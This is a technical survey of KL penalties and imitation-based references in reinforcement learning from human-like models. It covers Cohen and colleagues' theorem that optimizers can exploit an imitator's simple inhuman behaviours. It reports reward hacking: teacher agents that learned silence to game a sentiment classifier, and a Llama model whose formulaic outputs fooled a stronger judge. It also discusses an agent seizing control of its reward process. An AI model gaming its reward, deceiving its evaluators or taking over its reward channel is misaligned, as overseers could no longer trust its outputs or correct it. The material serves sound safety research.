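An imitator can have good coverage even if it mostly writes things no human would. Suppose a share w of B's replies are harmful ones the staff never send, and the rest follow H exactly. Every human reply is then 1/(1−w) times as likely under H as under B. The table gives the number of draws that guarantees an expected reward within 0.01 of the staff's when selection uses an accurate reward. The last column shows the result of the same number of draws if the reward model mistakenly ranks the harmful replies highest.

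| Harmful share of B's replies | KL(H‖B) | Largest H/B | Draws needed with an accurate reward | Chance of a harmful reply with the flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1.001 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 1.11 | 11 | 69% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 2 | 19 | 99.9998% |
| 90% | 2.30 | 10 | 93 | 100% |

If the reward is accurate, even the worst of these imitators is a usable starting point, because selection discards the harmful replies. In general, Cov_N = 0 guarantees only that B gives human replies a total probability of at least 1/N, so at N = 100, up to 99% of B's output could be replies no human would write.

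The performance guarantee for KL-penalized learning can also hold while the assistant misbehaves. Suppose the staff never make false refund promises and the imitator makes them in 0.1% of replies. The reward model scores those promises at 10 and everything else at 5. With λ = 0.5, the theorem guarantees an average proxy reward of at least 4.9995. The optimal policy exceeds this with an average of 9.78, but 96% of its replies are false promises.

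An accurate reward would prevent this, but a guarantee about average performance would still only weakly limit rare disasters. If performance is scored from 0 to 1, a policy could send a harmful reply in 1% of cases and still have an average score within 0.01 of the staff's.

Some ways of improving coverage also make inhuman behaviour more likely. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* builds its clone by adding one to the count of every action in every situation, so that the clone never rules out something the expert might do. If a situation appears eight times in the record and allows four actions, each action the expert never took there gets probability 1/12. This helps if the expert would occasionally take the action, but is risky if the expert was avoiding it.

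Data from the staff can't resolve this. Suppose two imitators both follow H in 99.9% of their replies. In the remaining 0.1%, one makes false promises and the other uses a harmless greeting that the staff never use. Both give every human reply the same probability, so their log loss, coverage and performance guarantees are identical. A company could tell them apart by reading their replies. Reading 10,000 from each would almost certainly reveal a habit that occurs once in a thousand replies, but would probably miss one that occurs once in a million. An optimizer with a modest KL budget can still make that rarer habit common.

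## Why a cautious imitator leaves room for simple inhuman behaviour

An imitator that handles uncertainty well gives some probability to actions its demonstrators would never take, because no record of their behaviour can rule out all such actions. Cohen and colleagues argue that an optimizer can exploit this caution, and that collecting more human data does little to prevent this.

The argument starts with a Bayesian imitator in a situation missing from its data. The imitator can't be sure what the demonstrators would do, so it must give some probability to actions they would never take. Simple behaviours, meaning those a short computer program can produce, keep the most probability because the imitator treats simple explanations as more likely. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are also simple in this sense, since a short program can implement "find whatever earns the most reward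 and do it". An optimizer can therefore adopt such a policy on a small KL budget.

This is dangerous only if earning nearly maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could earn the most reward by taking control of the process that issues it. The customer-service equivalent is an assistant that promises everyone a refund. The danger comes from the optimizer, not from imitation itself. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

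### Program length and the Bayesian mixture

A Bayesian imitator starts with many hypotheses about how its demonstrators behave. Each hypothesis ν gives a probability to every possible sequence of actions and has a prior weight w(ν). The imitator's prediction is the weighted average

B(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)

As data arrive, each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted them. The updated weights, rescaled to sum to one, are the posterior.

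Cohen and colleagues take their hypotheses and weights from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction. The hypotheses are all the computer programs that output predictions. A program ℓ bits long has prior weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

This imitator has a strong guarantee of the usual kind. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard result that if the true source H is among the hypotheses, the total KL(H‖B) over any number of steps is at most log(1/w(H)). If the shortest program for the staff's behaviour were a million bits long, the total would never exceed a million bits, and the average per step would shrink towards zero.

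But that is an average over what the staff do. Suppose the company starts selling subscriptions, which no customer has asked about before. One hypothesis is that the staff answer every question honestly, and another is that they do so except about subscriptions, where they promise a refund to anyone who asks. Both fit the existing record equally well. If the second takes 20 more bits to write down, it has about a millionth of the weight of the first, and no amount of data about other products will change that ratio.

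When a staff member finally answers a subscription question honestly, the second hypothesis adds about a millionth of a nat to the imitator's loss. An optimizer needs at most about 20 bits of KL (13.9 nats) to follow that hypothesis in every conversation.

### Splicing a new policy onto every hypothesis

The main theorem generalizes this example. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, let h be the history so far, and let U be a utility function that scores complete histories between 0 and 1. Choose any target v below the highest expected utility that any policy could get, according to the imitator's own predictions of how the world will respond. Then some policy P beats the target, with

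KL(P‖B) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × B(h)) + d bits

where d is a constant. The printed theorem divides this sum by log 2, but the proof supports the smaller figure given here. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

The proof makes a modified copy of each program in the imitator's collection. The copy runs the original program until E happens, then searches for a policy that beats the target and follows that policy. The added code is the same for every program, and its length Δ is the sum on the right of the bound. Each copy therefore has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of its original.

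Before E, a copy and its original make identical predictions, so the data don't change their relative posterior weights. When E first happens, the copies together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior weight, and from then on they all predict the same policy, P. So B gives any sequence of future actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that P gives it. The logarithm of P/B is therefore at most Δ bits, and so is its average under P, which is the KL divergence.

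The KL divergence from switching to the simple behaviour doesn't grow with the length of the agent's remaining life, because the imitator B conditions on what the agent has already done. After the first few strange refund promises, the hypotheses that predicted them gain weight, and B assigns more probability to further ones. Continuing after the switch therefore adds almost no divergence. The optimizer can also postpone the switch, since imitating B adds no divergence, and then use all the divergence it is allowed when something new happens.

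A budget below Δ protects only partially. A policy that makes the switch with probability p, and otherwise imitates B, has a KL of at most p × Δ bits. In the subscription example, the switch is about as improbable under B as the earlier one-in-a-million disaster, so a budget of 1.40 nats again allows it in about 13% of conversations.

### What each term costs

| Term | What the added code has to specify | Size |
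|---|---|---|
| K(U) | The utility function | Very short if utility is the sum of the rewards the agent observes |
| K(E) | The event that triggers the switch | Short for events that are easy to describe |
| K(v × B(h)) | A number that tells the search when it has found a good enough policy | About 60 bits for a history that takes a trillion bits to encode |
| d | A tree search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements | Fixed, whatever the event, the date or the length of the agent's life |

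The third term is needed because the search can only approximate a policy's value from below, so the program must include a target score. That score depends on the probability of the history so far, which is extremely small. But v is adjustable, so the program can use a round number just below the best possible score. For a history that takes a trillion bits to encode, specifying a number within 1% of the best score takes about 40 bits for the exponent (as a power of two), roughly 10 to mark where the exponent ends, and 7 for precision.

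A budget of ten nats is about 14 bits, and the third term can be several times larger. The search code would probably take hundreds or thousands more bits in any ordinary programming language. So the theorem does not show that a ten-nat budget lets an agent take control of its reward. The theorem is more worrying for agents that act for a long time under a per-token limit. At 0.04 nats per token, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens has a total budget of 4,000 nats, or about 5,800 bits, which could be enough for a substantial program.

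### Why more data helps so slowly

The number of human actions in the training data does not appear in the bound. As data accumulate, the simplest events stop being novel, so K(E) rises over time. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The proof uses the current time step. "It is now step T" is an event that has never happened before, and some large values of T have very short descriptions. After a trillion steps, the next power of two is 2^40. After a trillion trillion, it is 2^80, and writing down 80 takes only about one bit more than writing down 40. In both cases, the history at most doubles before the agent reaches that step. The third term in the KL bound grows faster than the description of T, but only by about one bit each time the history doubles, so doubling the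 human record raises the bound by less than one nat.

Cohen and colleagues offer self-driving cars as a practical analogue, since they keep encountering unprecedented road conditions even with enormous datasets. The analogy is only partial, because more data can cover the situations a company expects its assistant to face. In the example, the staff's first few hundred replies about subscriptions would remove the problem for that product but not for the next one.

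### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this kind of failure in a real language model. They simulated a conversation between a teacher and a student using the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy for the agent that wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. The agent tried to maximize the sum of its rewards over a 256-token episode.

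The agent had a fixed KL budget for each episode. At each token, the network set the fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the remaining budget then fell by log(P/B) for the token the agent wrote. The total budget per episode grew from zero to its final value over the first half of training. Three agents had final budgets of 20 nats and four had 10, though Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

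The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so many fit into an episode. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. The 10-nat budget was too small for the change in spacing or for reliably silencing the student, but the 10-nat agents used almost all of it trying to silence the student and had moderate success.

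GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Which it judged better | Which it judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agents | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agents | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

Optimization made the teacher worse and simpler, and the larger budget did more damage. Cohen and colleagues point out that e^10 is about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the data than from the model that imitates them. Their guess is plausible, but they did not measure it. Mixtral's data may also include damaged or badly formatted transcripts, where empty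 lines are more common than in real teaching.

The experiment does not test the most distinctive part of the theory. Silence is simple and probably close to optimal for this reward, but, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, its optimality is not what makes it simple. Also, no unprecedented event triggered the switch. Testing the role of simplicity would require comparing a simple inhuman strategy with a complicated one that earns the same reward, and the experiment does not do this.

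Other explanations therefore remain open. A LessWrong reader of Cohen and colleagues saw a resemblance to adversarial examples, where a small change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. Such changes often look like noise, so an optimizer may be able to exploit an imitator through behaviour that isn't simple. In the abstract of their 2025 conference version, Cohen and colleagues write that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

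### Total and per-token budgets in practice

The agents used most of their KL in the first few replies, as the theorem's proof would suggest. Once the transcript contained several empty replies, the base model assigned higher probability to further ones, so continuing added little KL. Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents.

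A 20-nat agent in a long episode and a 10-nat agent in a short one can both use an average of 0.039 nats per token. But the 20-nat agent can make a switch that would exceed the 10-nat agent's limit, and it then has more of the episode left in which to benefit. A per-token limit becomes looser as episodes get longer, because the total number of nats it allows grows while the switch requires the same number.

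Penalizing KL has a related weakness. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual method, a constant penalty of λ per nat of KL, but found no value of λ that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the rewards outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. A switch to silence that adds 14 nats of KL is penalized by 14λ only once, while the extra reward from silence accumulates for as long as the conversation lasts.

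The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement for language models, in which the reward model's score arrives at the end of a reply and the KL penalty is spread across its tokens. The token penalties still add up to a penalty on the whole reply. However, some systems divide the KL by the sequence length, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Unless they also scale down the reward, the same switch in behaviour is penalized a tenth as much in a reply ten times as long.

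Useful training also concentrates its changes at a few token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. One trained model showed almost no divergence from the base model at more than 83% of token positions, and a more tightly constrained one at more than 98%. The differences were largest near the start of a response. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers progressively recovered the gain in accuracy. Averaging the divergence over all tokens would make these changes look negligible.

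Even without a KL penalty, training may favour switches to inhuman behaviour that add little KL from the imitator. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) finds that when many policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends towards the one with the smallest KL from the original model. If several inhuman strategies earned the same reward, training would then favour whichever was most probable under the imitator.

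### Does the theorem apply to trained networks?

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. Cohen and colleagues show that the theorem still holds in the limit for increasingly accurate computable approximations, but we can infer little from this about any particular network. More broadly, they argue that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry as real systems become more careful. This warning is reasonable, but it gives no estimate of how much KL a real agent would need.

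The forum post *Proof idea* argues that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with bounded length, running time and memory. If that is right, a spliced program counts only if the network can run it, so the high-reward policy has to be quick to run as well as short to describe. An exhaustive search over policies would take far too much time, whereas "say nothing" takes almost none. Many crude exploits meet both requirements, but an elaborate plan may not.

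The constants are also uncertain. Genewein and colleagues note that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language, up to an additive constant that can be large for short strings. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) adds that, with a finite set of hypotheses, any prior that rules nothing out is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. We therefore can't predict much from an imitator's preference for simple behaviour until we know which behaviours are simple for that imitator. Repetition and empty lines are likely candidates for a model trained on web text, but this has to be tested.

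A stronger preference for short programs would not solve the problem. If each extra bit divided a program's weight by four instead of two, the switch would require at most 2Δ bits instead of Δ, so doubling the budget would be enough. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction*, another forum post, argues that such a change would also damage the predictor by making its conclusions depend on arbitrary details of how each program is written, and possibly by making it overconfident.

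Trained networks behave like Bayesian predictors in some tests. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) finds that transformers favour the simpler of two hypotheses that both fit the examples in their input, and gives a Bayesian explanation. Genewein and colleagues review experiments in which small networks closely match exact Bayesian predictions, but stress that nothing guarantees this match outside the training distribution. Transformers trained on sequences of 256 steps failed badly on sequences of 1,024, which the exact Bayesian method handled perfectly.

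The theorem concerns new situations, where the resemblance is least reliable. A real network might give an inhuman action much less or much more probability than the theorem requires.

The proof also depends on the imitator treating the agent's actions as evidence. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) proposes a Solomonoff-style imitator that updates its beliefs only on the world's responses, not on its own actions, and proves that its total divergence from the behaviour it should copy is finite. With such an imitator as the reference, the spliced hypotheses would not gain weight merely because the agent had followed them, so the optimizer might incur the KL penalty for the switch again at every action. Ordinary language models, however, predict the next token from everything in the context, including text that the agent wrote.

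### Later experiments with KL penalties

None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here tests the theorem directly, but several are relevant to its premises. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judge models to copy a stronger judge's scores, then used the small judges' scores as the reward. When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, the reward kept rising while the stronger judge's score eventually fell. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty by default because they had not seen one improve performance.

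When the judges reasoned before scoring, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned a short formula that it could adapt to almost any request, and its outputs also fooled the stronger judge. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, the model beat the baseline about 90% of the time. This is some evidence that high-reward policies can be simple, since one formula worked for very different requests. But training had no KL penalty, so we can't tell from this result how large a KL budget the formula would need.

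Stronger KL penalties can suppress exploits, but they can also remove the gains from training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without regularization exploited its grader in 49.8% of cases. Increasing the weight of the KL penalty reduced this rate, but it also kept accuracy within three points of the untrained model, so most of the benefit of training disappeared. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which training was already reducing reward hacking. A strong penalty cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it kept the model close to the base model's mixture of good and bad answers.

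A KL penalty applies to any departure from the imitator, whether or not a human would have made it. The imitator may assign some probability to a behaviour that the people it imitates would never choose, and the penalty for that behaviour can be smaller than the penalty for a useful skill the imitator lacks. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose changing the imitator so that it withholds probability and asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree.

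## Imitators that never overstate the human's probabilities

An imitator that withholds probability can meet a one-sided condition: B(x) ≤ H(x) for every reply x. It may understate how often the staff would write something, but it never overstates it. Then for any policy P and any reply x,

log [P(x)/B(x)] ≥ log [P(x)/H(x)]

and averaging both sides under P gives

KL(P‖B) ≥ KL(P‖H)

As Cohen and colleagues point out, any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the human. This is the earlier bound with C equal to one. A finite KL from B now rules out every reply the staff would never write.

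If the imitator B never overstates the human H's probabilities, then B's probabilities sum to less than one unless B copies H exactly. B uses the remainder to ask a human or to abstain. If B never overstates the probability of a token, whatever came before it, then B also never overstates the probability of a whole reply of any length, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities.

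Such an imitator is as good a reference as the staff, but no better. A KL budget measured from the imitator still allows rare disasters, as would one measured from the staff. With the careful staff of the earlier example, best-of-100 would again send a false refund promise in at most one reply in ten million, provided that draws of "ask" count toward the hundred.

### Taking the minimum over plausible hypotheses

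*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) shows how to keep B(x) from exceeding H(x), with high probability, without knowing H(x). Its imitator starts with weighted hypotheses about the demonstrator, as an ordinary Bayesian imitator does. It ranks them by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives. If H is among them, this minimum can't exceed H(x). Wrong hypotheses don't break the bound, since they can only lower the minimum further.

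Suppose a customer asks about the new subscriptions, and the imitator has three hypotheses about how the staff would answer.

| | Weight | Explain the terms | Offer a callback | Falsely promise a refund | Ask the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.700 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.299 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Bayesian average | | 0.739 | 0.260 | 0.001 | 0 |
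| Minimum, α = 0.01 | | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Minimum, α = 0.0001 | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A policy that promises everyone a refund has a KL of 6.9 nats from the Bayesian average but an infinite KL from either minimum. Measuring KL from a minimum also makes harmless policies look farther from the staff than they are. If hypothesis 1 is true, a policy that always explains the terms is 0.22 nats from the staff but 0.51 nats from the minimum with α = 0.01.

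With α = 0.0001, the imitator keeps hypothesis 3, which never agrees with the other two, so it always asks. One honest answer from the staff eliminates hypothesis 3, and the probability of asking drops to 0.2. A Bayesian imitator would also abandon hypothesis 3 after that answer, but it isn't required to get the answer before an optimizer exploits the hypothesis.

If α is too large, the imitator may discard the true hypothesis. If the staff really do follow hypothesis 3, the imitator with α = 0.01 has done this, and it explains the terms 60% of the time when the staff never would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator never discards the true hypothesis, where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. The reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior weight starts at 1/w and does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most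 α/w. For a true hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million, 99% confidence requires an α of 10^(−8).

### Questions, missing hypotheses and computation

A small α means more questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is at most

A × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of available actions. The total is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop. A probability that fell as one over the square root of the step number would be consistent with the theorem, and would mean about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

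The constant is enormous, but a simulation suggests that the actual number of questions can be modest. In the simulation, a travel agency employee chooses restaurants for three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly don't fit their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 hypotheses about the employee and an α of 10^(−14). Over 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which brought a request, it asked an average of about 487 questions, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. With equal prior weights, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes would be about 10^50.

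Restaurant recommendations are four yes-or-no choices, whereas a written reply has hundreds of tokens. If the imitator withholds 1% of its probability at each token, it has only a 5% chance of finishing a 300-token reply without asking. This also uses up KL budget, because a policy that always answers has a KL from B of at least −log of the total probability B gives to finished replies, which here is 3 nats before any optimization. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act as well. They suggest giving interrupted histories a utility of zero, so that the optimizer acts whenever its KL budget allows.

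Asking also changes the probabilities of replies. When the imitator asks with probability θ, a staff member answers, and the two together produce reply x with probability B(x) + θH(x). This can be as high as (1 + θ)H(x), and over a long series of decisions the factors of 1 + θ multiply. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda still bound the probability of a bad event, provided the world responds the same way whoever chose the action. But the bound falls only with the cube of the logarithm of the human's probability of that event, so a far more careful human lowers it only a little.

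The more serious difficulty is the assumption that H is among the hypotheses. If it isn't, every hypothesis the imitator keeps may overstate the probability of the same action, and the minimum will then overstate it too. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this assumption is often unrealistic and that they have no general advice on estimating w, which one needs to choose α. They hope that a good enough approximation to H would suffice, but do not prove it.

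Cohen and colleagues sum up their remedy as replacing "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" with "Don't do anything I might never do". No one knows how to build a practical version. They could test their warning about ordinary imitators on Mixtral, but no comparable model exists for the remedy, so it has no experimental support. An ensemble of networks might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

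### Minima over several models

Several groups have nonetheless taken minima over a handful of trained models, mostly for other purposes. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. Each round of their algorithm draws a reply from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the reply with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities the models give it) / (average of all k)

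and it abstains if R rounds pass without an acceptance. Multiplying the chance of drawing a reply by the chance of accepting it shows that each round outputs x with probability equal to the average of the s smallest. With s = 1 and R = 1 this is the plain minimum.

For any event, the algorithm's probability is at most R times the average probability under the s models that make the event least likely. Suppose one of three imitators sometimes falsely promises refunds and the other two never do. With s = 2, the algorithm never makes these promises. If all three learned the habit from the same faulty records, it can survive, because the guarantee compares the output only with the models, not with the staff they imitate.

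Choosing s = 1 gives the lowest risk, but a single bad model can then force abstention by giving every ordinary reply a probability of zero. With two safe models out of three and s = 2, abstention depends on the safe models' overlap, which is the sum over all replies of the smaller of their two probabilities. If the overlap is 0.2, the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can lower both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk.

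Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in each picture. The algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. However, the other two sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. The overlap between separately trained language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the text. They suggest building models around a shared target, such as the output of a small model too weak to hide anything harmful.

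Rescaling the minimum to sum to one avoids abstention. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, did this with two models trained on separate halves of a dataset, so that a copyrighted work could influence only one of them. The rescaled model can overstate the unaffected model's probabilities by a factor of up to 1/(1 − V), where V is the total variation distance between the two models, so the factor can reach 100 when V = 0.99. The protection also applies to only one prompt at a time, and *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) notes that it guarantees nothing against a user who sends many.

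Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, take the minimum of two models' probabilities at each token and rescale. They fine-tuned two copies of a language model on data that taught both to end with a joke, but taught each to begin with a different unwanted prefix. Consensus sampling over whole outputs abstained on every request. When they instead took the minimum token by token and trained a new model on the results, 94% of 320 responses kept the joke and none contained either prefix. However, the rescaling factors multiply along the reply, so the one-sided condition no longer holds.

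Narang and colleagues also explain why a developer can't get the same effect by adding KL penalties against several imitators. The policy that minimizes KL(P‖B₁) + KL(P‖B₂) is the rescaled geometric mean of the two. If one imitator makes false promises in one in a thousand replies and the other in one in a million, the geometric mean is about 32 times the minimum.

All these methods depend on the models failing in different ways. When Narang and colleagues required only three of four models to agree, bad medical answers rose from 1 in 80 to 36 in 80 as the number of models trained on bad advice rose from one to three. Even when all the models agree, they can all be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that when four models from different families gave the same answer, they were right 99.5% of the time on one mathematics benchmark but only 77% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

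### Falling back on an estimated baseline

A different approach allows for the imitator's errors in both directions and bounds the loss in average reward. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) studies agents that learn from a fixed record of someone else's decisions. Its method copies that person, the baseline, wherever the record has too few examples of an action to judge it, and tries to do better elsewhere. Earlier versions needed the baseline's exact probabilities, but this one estimates them by counting.

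Average reward is an ordinary number, so the chaining is simple. The optimized policy's possible loss relative to the estimate adds to the estimate's loss relative to the true baseline. As a fraction of the largest possible total reward, the second loss is at most

2 × √[(3SA + 4 log(1/δ)) / (2N)]

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, for S states, A actions and N recorded episodes. No setting of the algorithm removes this term. If one did, a developer could take an empty record, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to match that policy.

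For 50 states, 4 actions, 2,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.78, so the guarantee is weak. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 12 million episodes. The estimate did much better in practice. On a simulated helicopter task with 10,000 recorded steps, the baseline scored 2.27 on average and a neural network trained to copy it scored 1.88. The softer of two versions of the method scored 3.54 with the true baseline and 3.30 with the network. With 3,000 steps, the scores were 2.99 and 2.48, and the share of runs that beat the baseline fell from 99% to 76%.

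These results hold on average, but the counting estimate can still be dangerous in situations where the pessimistic imitator would ask the human. When a situation is missing from the record, the estimate gives every action the same probability, including actions the human would never take.

### When the imitator understates the human

Lowering B always preserves the one-sided condition, but it can make a KL penalty unusable. Suppose the staff write an excellent reply 1% of the time. A policy that always sends it has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the staff. If the imitator gives the reply a probability of 10^(−12), the same policy is 27.6 nats from the imitator, and the penalty may rule it out.

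Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found a version of this in robot control. Their imitators choose each action from a bell curve, and a neural network sets its mean and its standard deviation, σ₀. In situations far from the demonstrations the network should be unsure, which means a large σ₀. Instead σ₀ shrank towards zero there as training went on, so the imitator became most confident where it knew least. If the optimized policy's bell curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the imitator's mean is μ₀, then

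KL(P‖B) = log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

If σ = 0.1 and the means differ by 0.5, the divergence is 1.6 nats when σ₀ is 0.5, 12.5 nats when it is 0.1, and about 1,300 nats when it is 0.01. The training gradients also grow with 1/σ₀². Rudner and colleagues confirmed the effect by holding an imitator's mean fixed and shrinking its variance. The penalty and the gradients exploded, and the agent learned slowly or its performance collapsed.

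This imitator also overstates some of the expert's probabilities. Its probabilities sum to one, so any probability missing from the expert's actions goes to its own mistaken guess, and the KL penalty pulls the optimizer towards that guess. The pessimistic imitator assigns the missing probability to asking the expert, which doesn't favor any action.

Setting a minimum on the variance stops the divergence from becoming infinite, but the variance still doesn't grow with distance from the data. Averaging an ensemble of networks did not fully prevent the collapse. Rudner and colleagues got good results from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from its examples. They compared imitators on a task in which a simulated hand opens a door, giving each the same mean and changing only how it computed its variance. Agents trained with the networks' variances succeeded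 at most 20% of the time, while the agent trained with the Gaussian process's variance nearly always succeeded.

The Gaussian process works because it spreads probability over many actions when its predictions are uncertain, which leaves the agent free to explore. This is useful in a simulator, where the agent can try again after a bad action. But a reward-seeking optimizer can exploit the same caution in an unfamiliar situation, and an agent in a simulator has no one to ask for help.

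## Heavy-tailed reward errors and the failure of KL penalties

Suppose the company had a perfect imitator, so that B equals H. A KL budget measured from B would then also be measured from the staff, and the only remaining error would be in the reward. The KL penalty can completely fail to limit the damage from this error, even though a policy close to B mostly writes the kind of replies that the reward model scores accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under B, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL near zero while their true reward is no better than B's.

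### The price of extreme rewards

Let S(x) be the probability under B that a reply's proxy reward exceeds x. The reward is heavy-tailed if, for every positive s, exp(sx) × S(x) goes to infinity as x grows.

Moving a small probability p onto replies that score above x raises the average reward by about px and adds at most about p × ln[1/S(x)] to the KL. Each point of reward therefore adds about ln[1/S(x)]/x nats, and a tail is heavy under this definition when that ratio falls to zero as x grows. For a standard normal reward, the ratio grows roughly as x/2. For an exponential reward with S(x) = e^(−x), it stays at one nat per point. For a heavy-tailed reward with S(x) = x^(−3), it is 0.02 nats per point at x = 1,000 and 0.00004 at x = 1,000,000.

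Predicted satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 can't be heavy-tailed. But the company might instead reward the assistant for the customer's predicted spending, which has no obvious upper limit.

### The construction

Kwa and colleagues choose a threshold t and a constant c smaller than t. Their policy P gives replies that score above t a total probability of c/t, and all other replies share the rest. Within each group, P keeps B's proportions. Replies above t contribute at least c to the average, because their probability is c/t and each scores more than t. The divergence is that of a two-outcome distribution:

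KL(P‖B) = (c/t) ln [(c/t)/S(t)] + (1 − c/t) ln [(1 − c/t)/(1 − S(t))]

As t grows, the second term goes to zero. The first is at most c × ln[1/S(t)]/t, which is c times the KL divergence needed per point of reward, so it goes to zero too.

Take S(x) = x^(−3) for x of at least 1. The average reward under B is 1.5, and replies above t average 1.5t. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, P draws 1% of its replies from above the threshold. This adds about 15 points to the average reward, and the KL is

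0.01 × ln(10,000,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.15 nats

A higher threshold t gives the same gain for less KL. If the share above the threshold shrinks a little more slowly than 1/t, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of t^(−0.8), the gain grows without limit.

| t | Gain with share 10/t | KL | Gain with share t^(−0.8) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 24 | 0.0005 |
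| 1,000,000,000 | 15 | 0.0000004 | 95 | 0.000003 |

Increasing λ doesn't help. Even with λ = 1,000, the policy that gains 15 points at t = 1,000,000 incurs a penalty of only 0.3. The average of exp(r/λ) under B is infinite for every λ, so the exponential tilt doesn't exist and the penalized objective has no maximum.

The construction also works for language models. P multiplies each complete reply's probability by a factor that depends only on the reply's reward, so P's KL over replies equals its KL over rewards. A model that writes token by token can produce any distribution over complete replies, including P.

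If the true reward is light-tailed, its average barely changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that its average under P approaches its average under B as the KL goes to zero. For a standard normal true reward, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality limits the change in the average to √(2 × KL). At 0.0003 nats, that is 0.024 points, so nearly all of the 15-point gain is error. This result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward.

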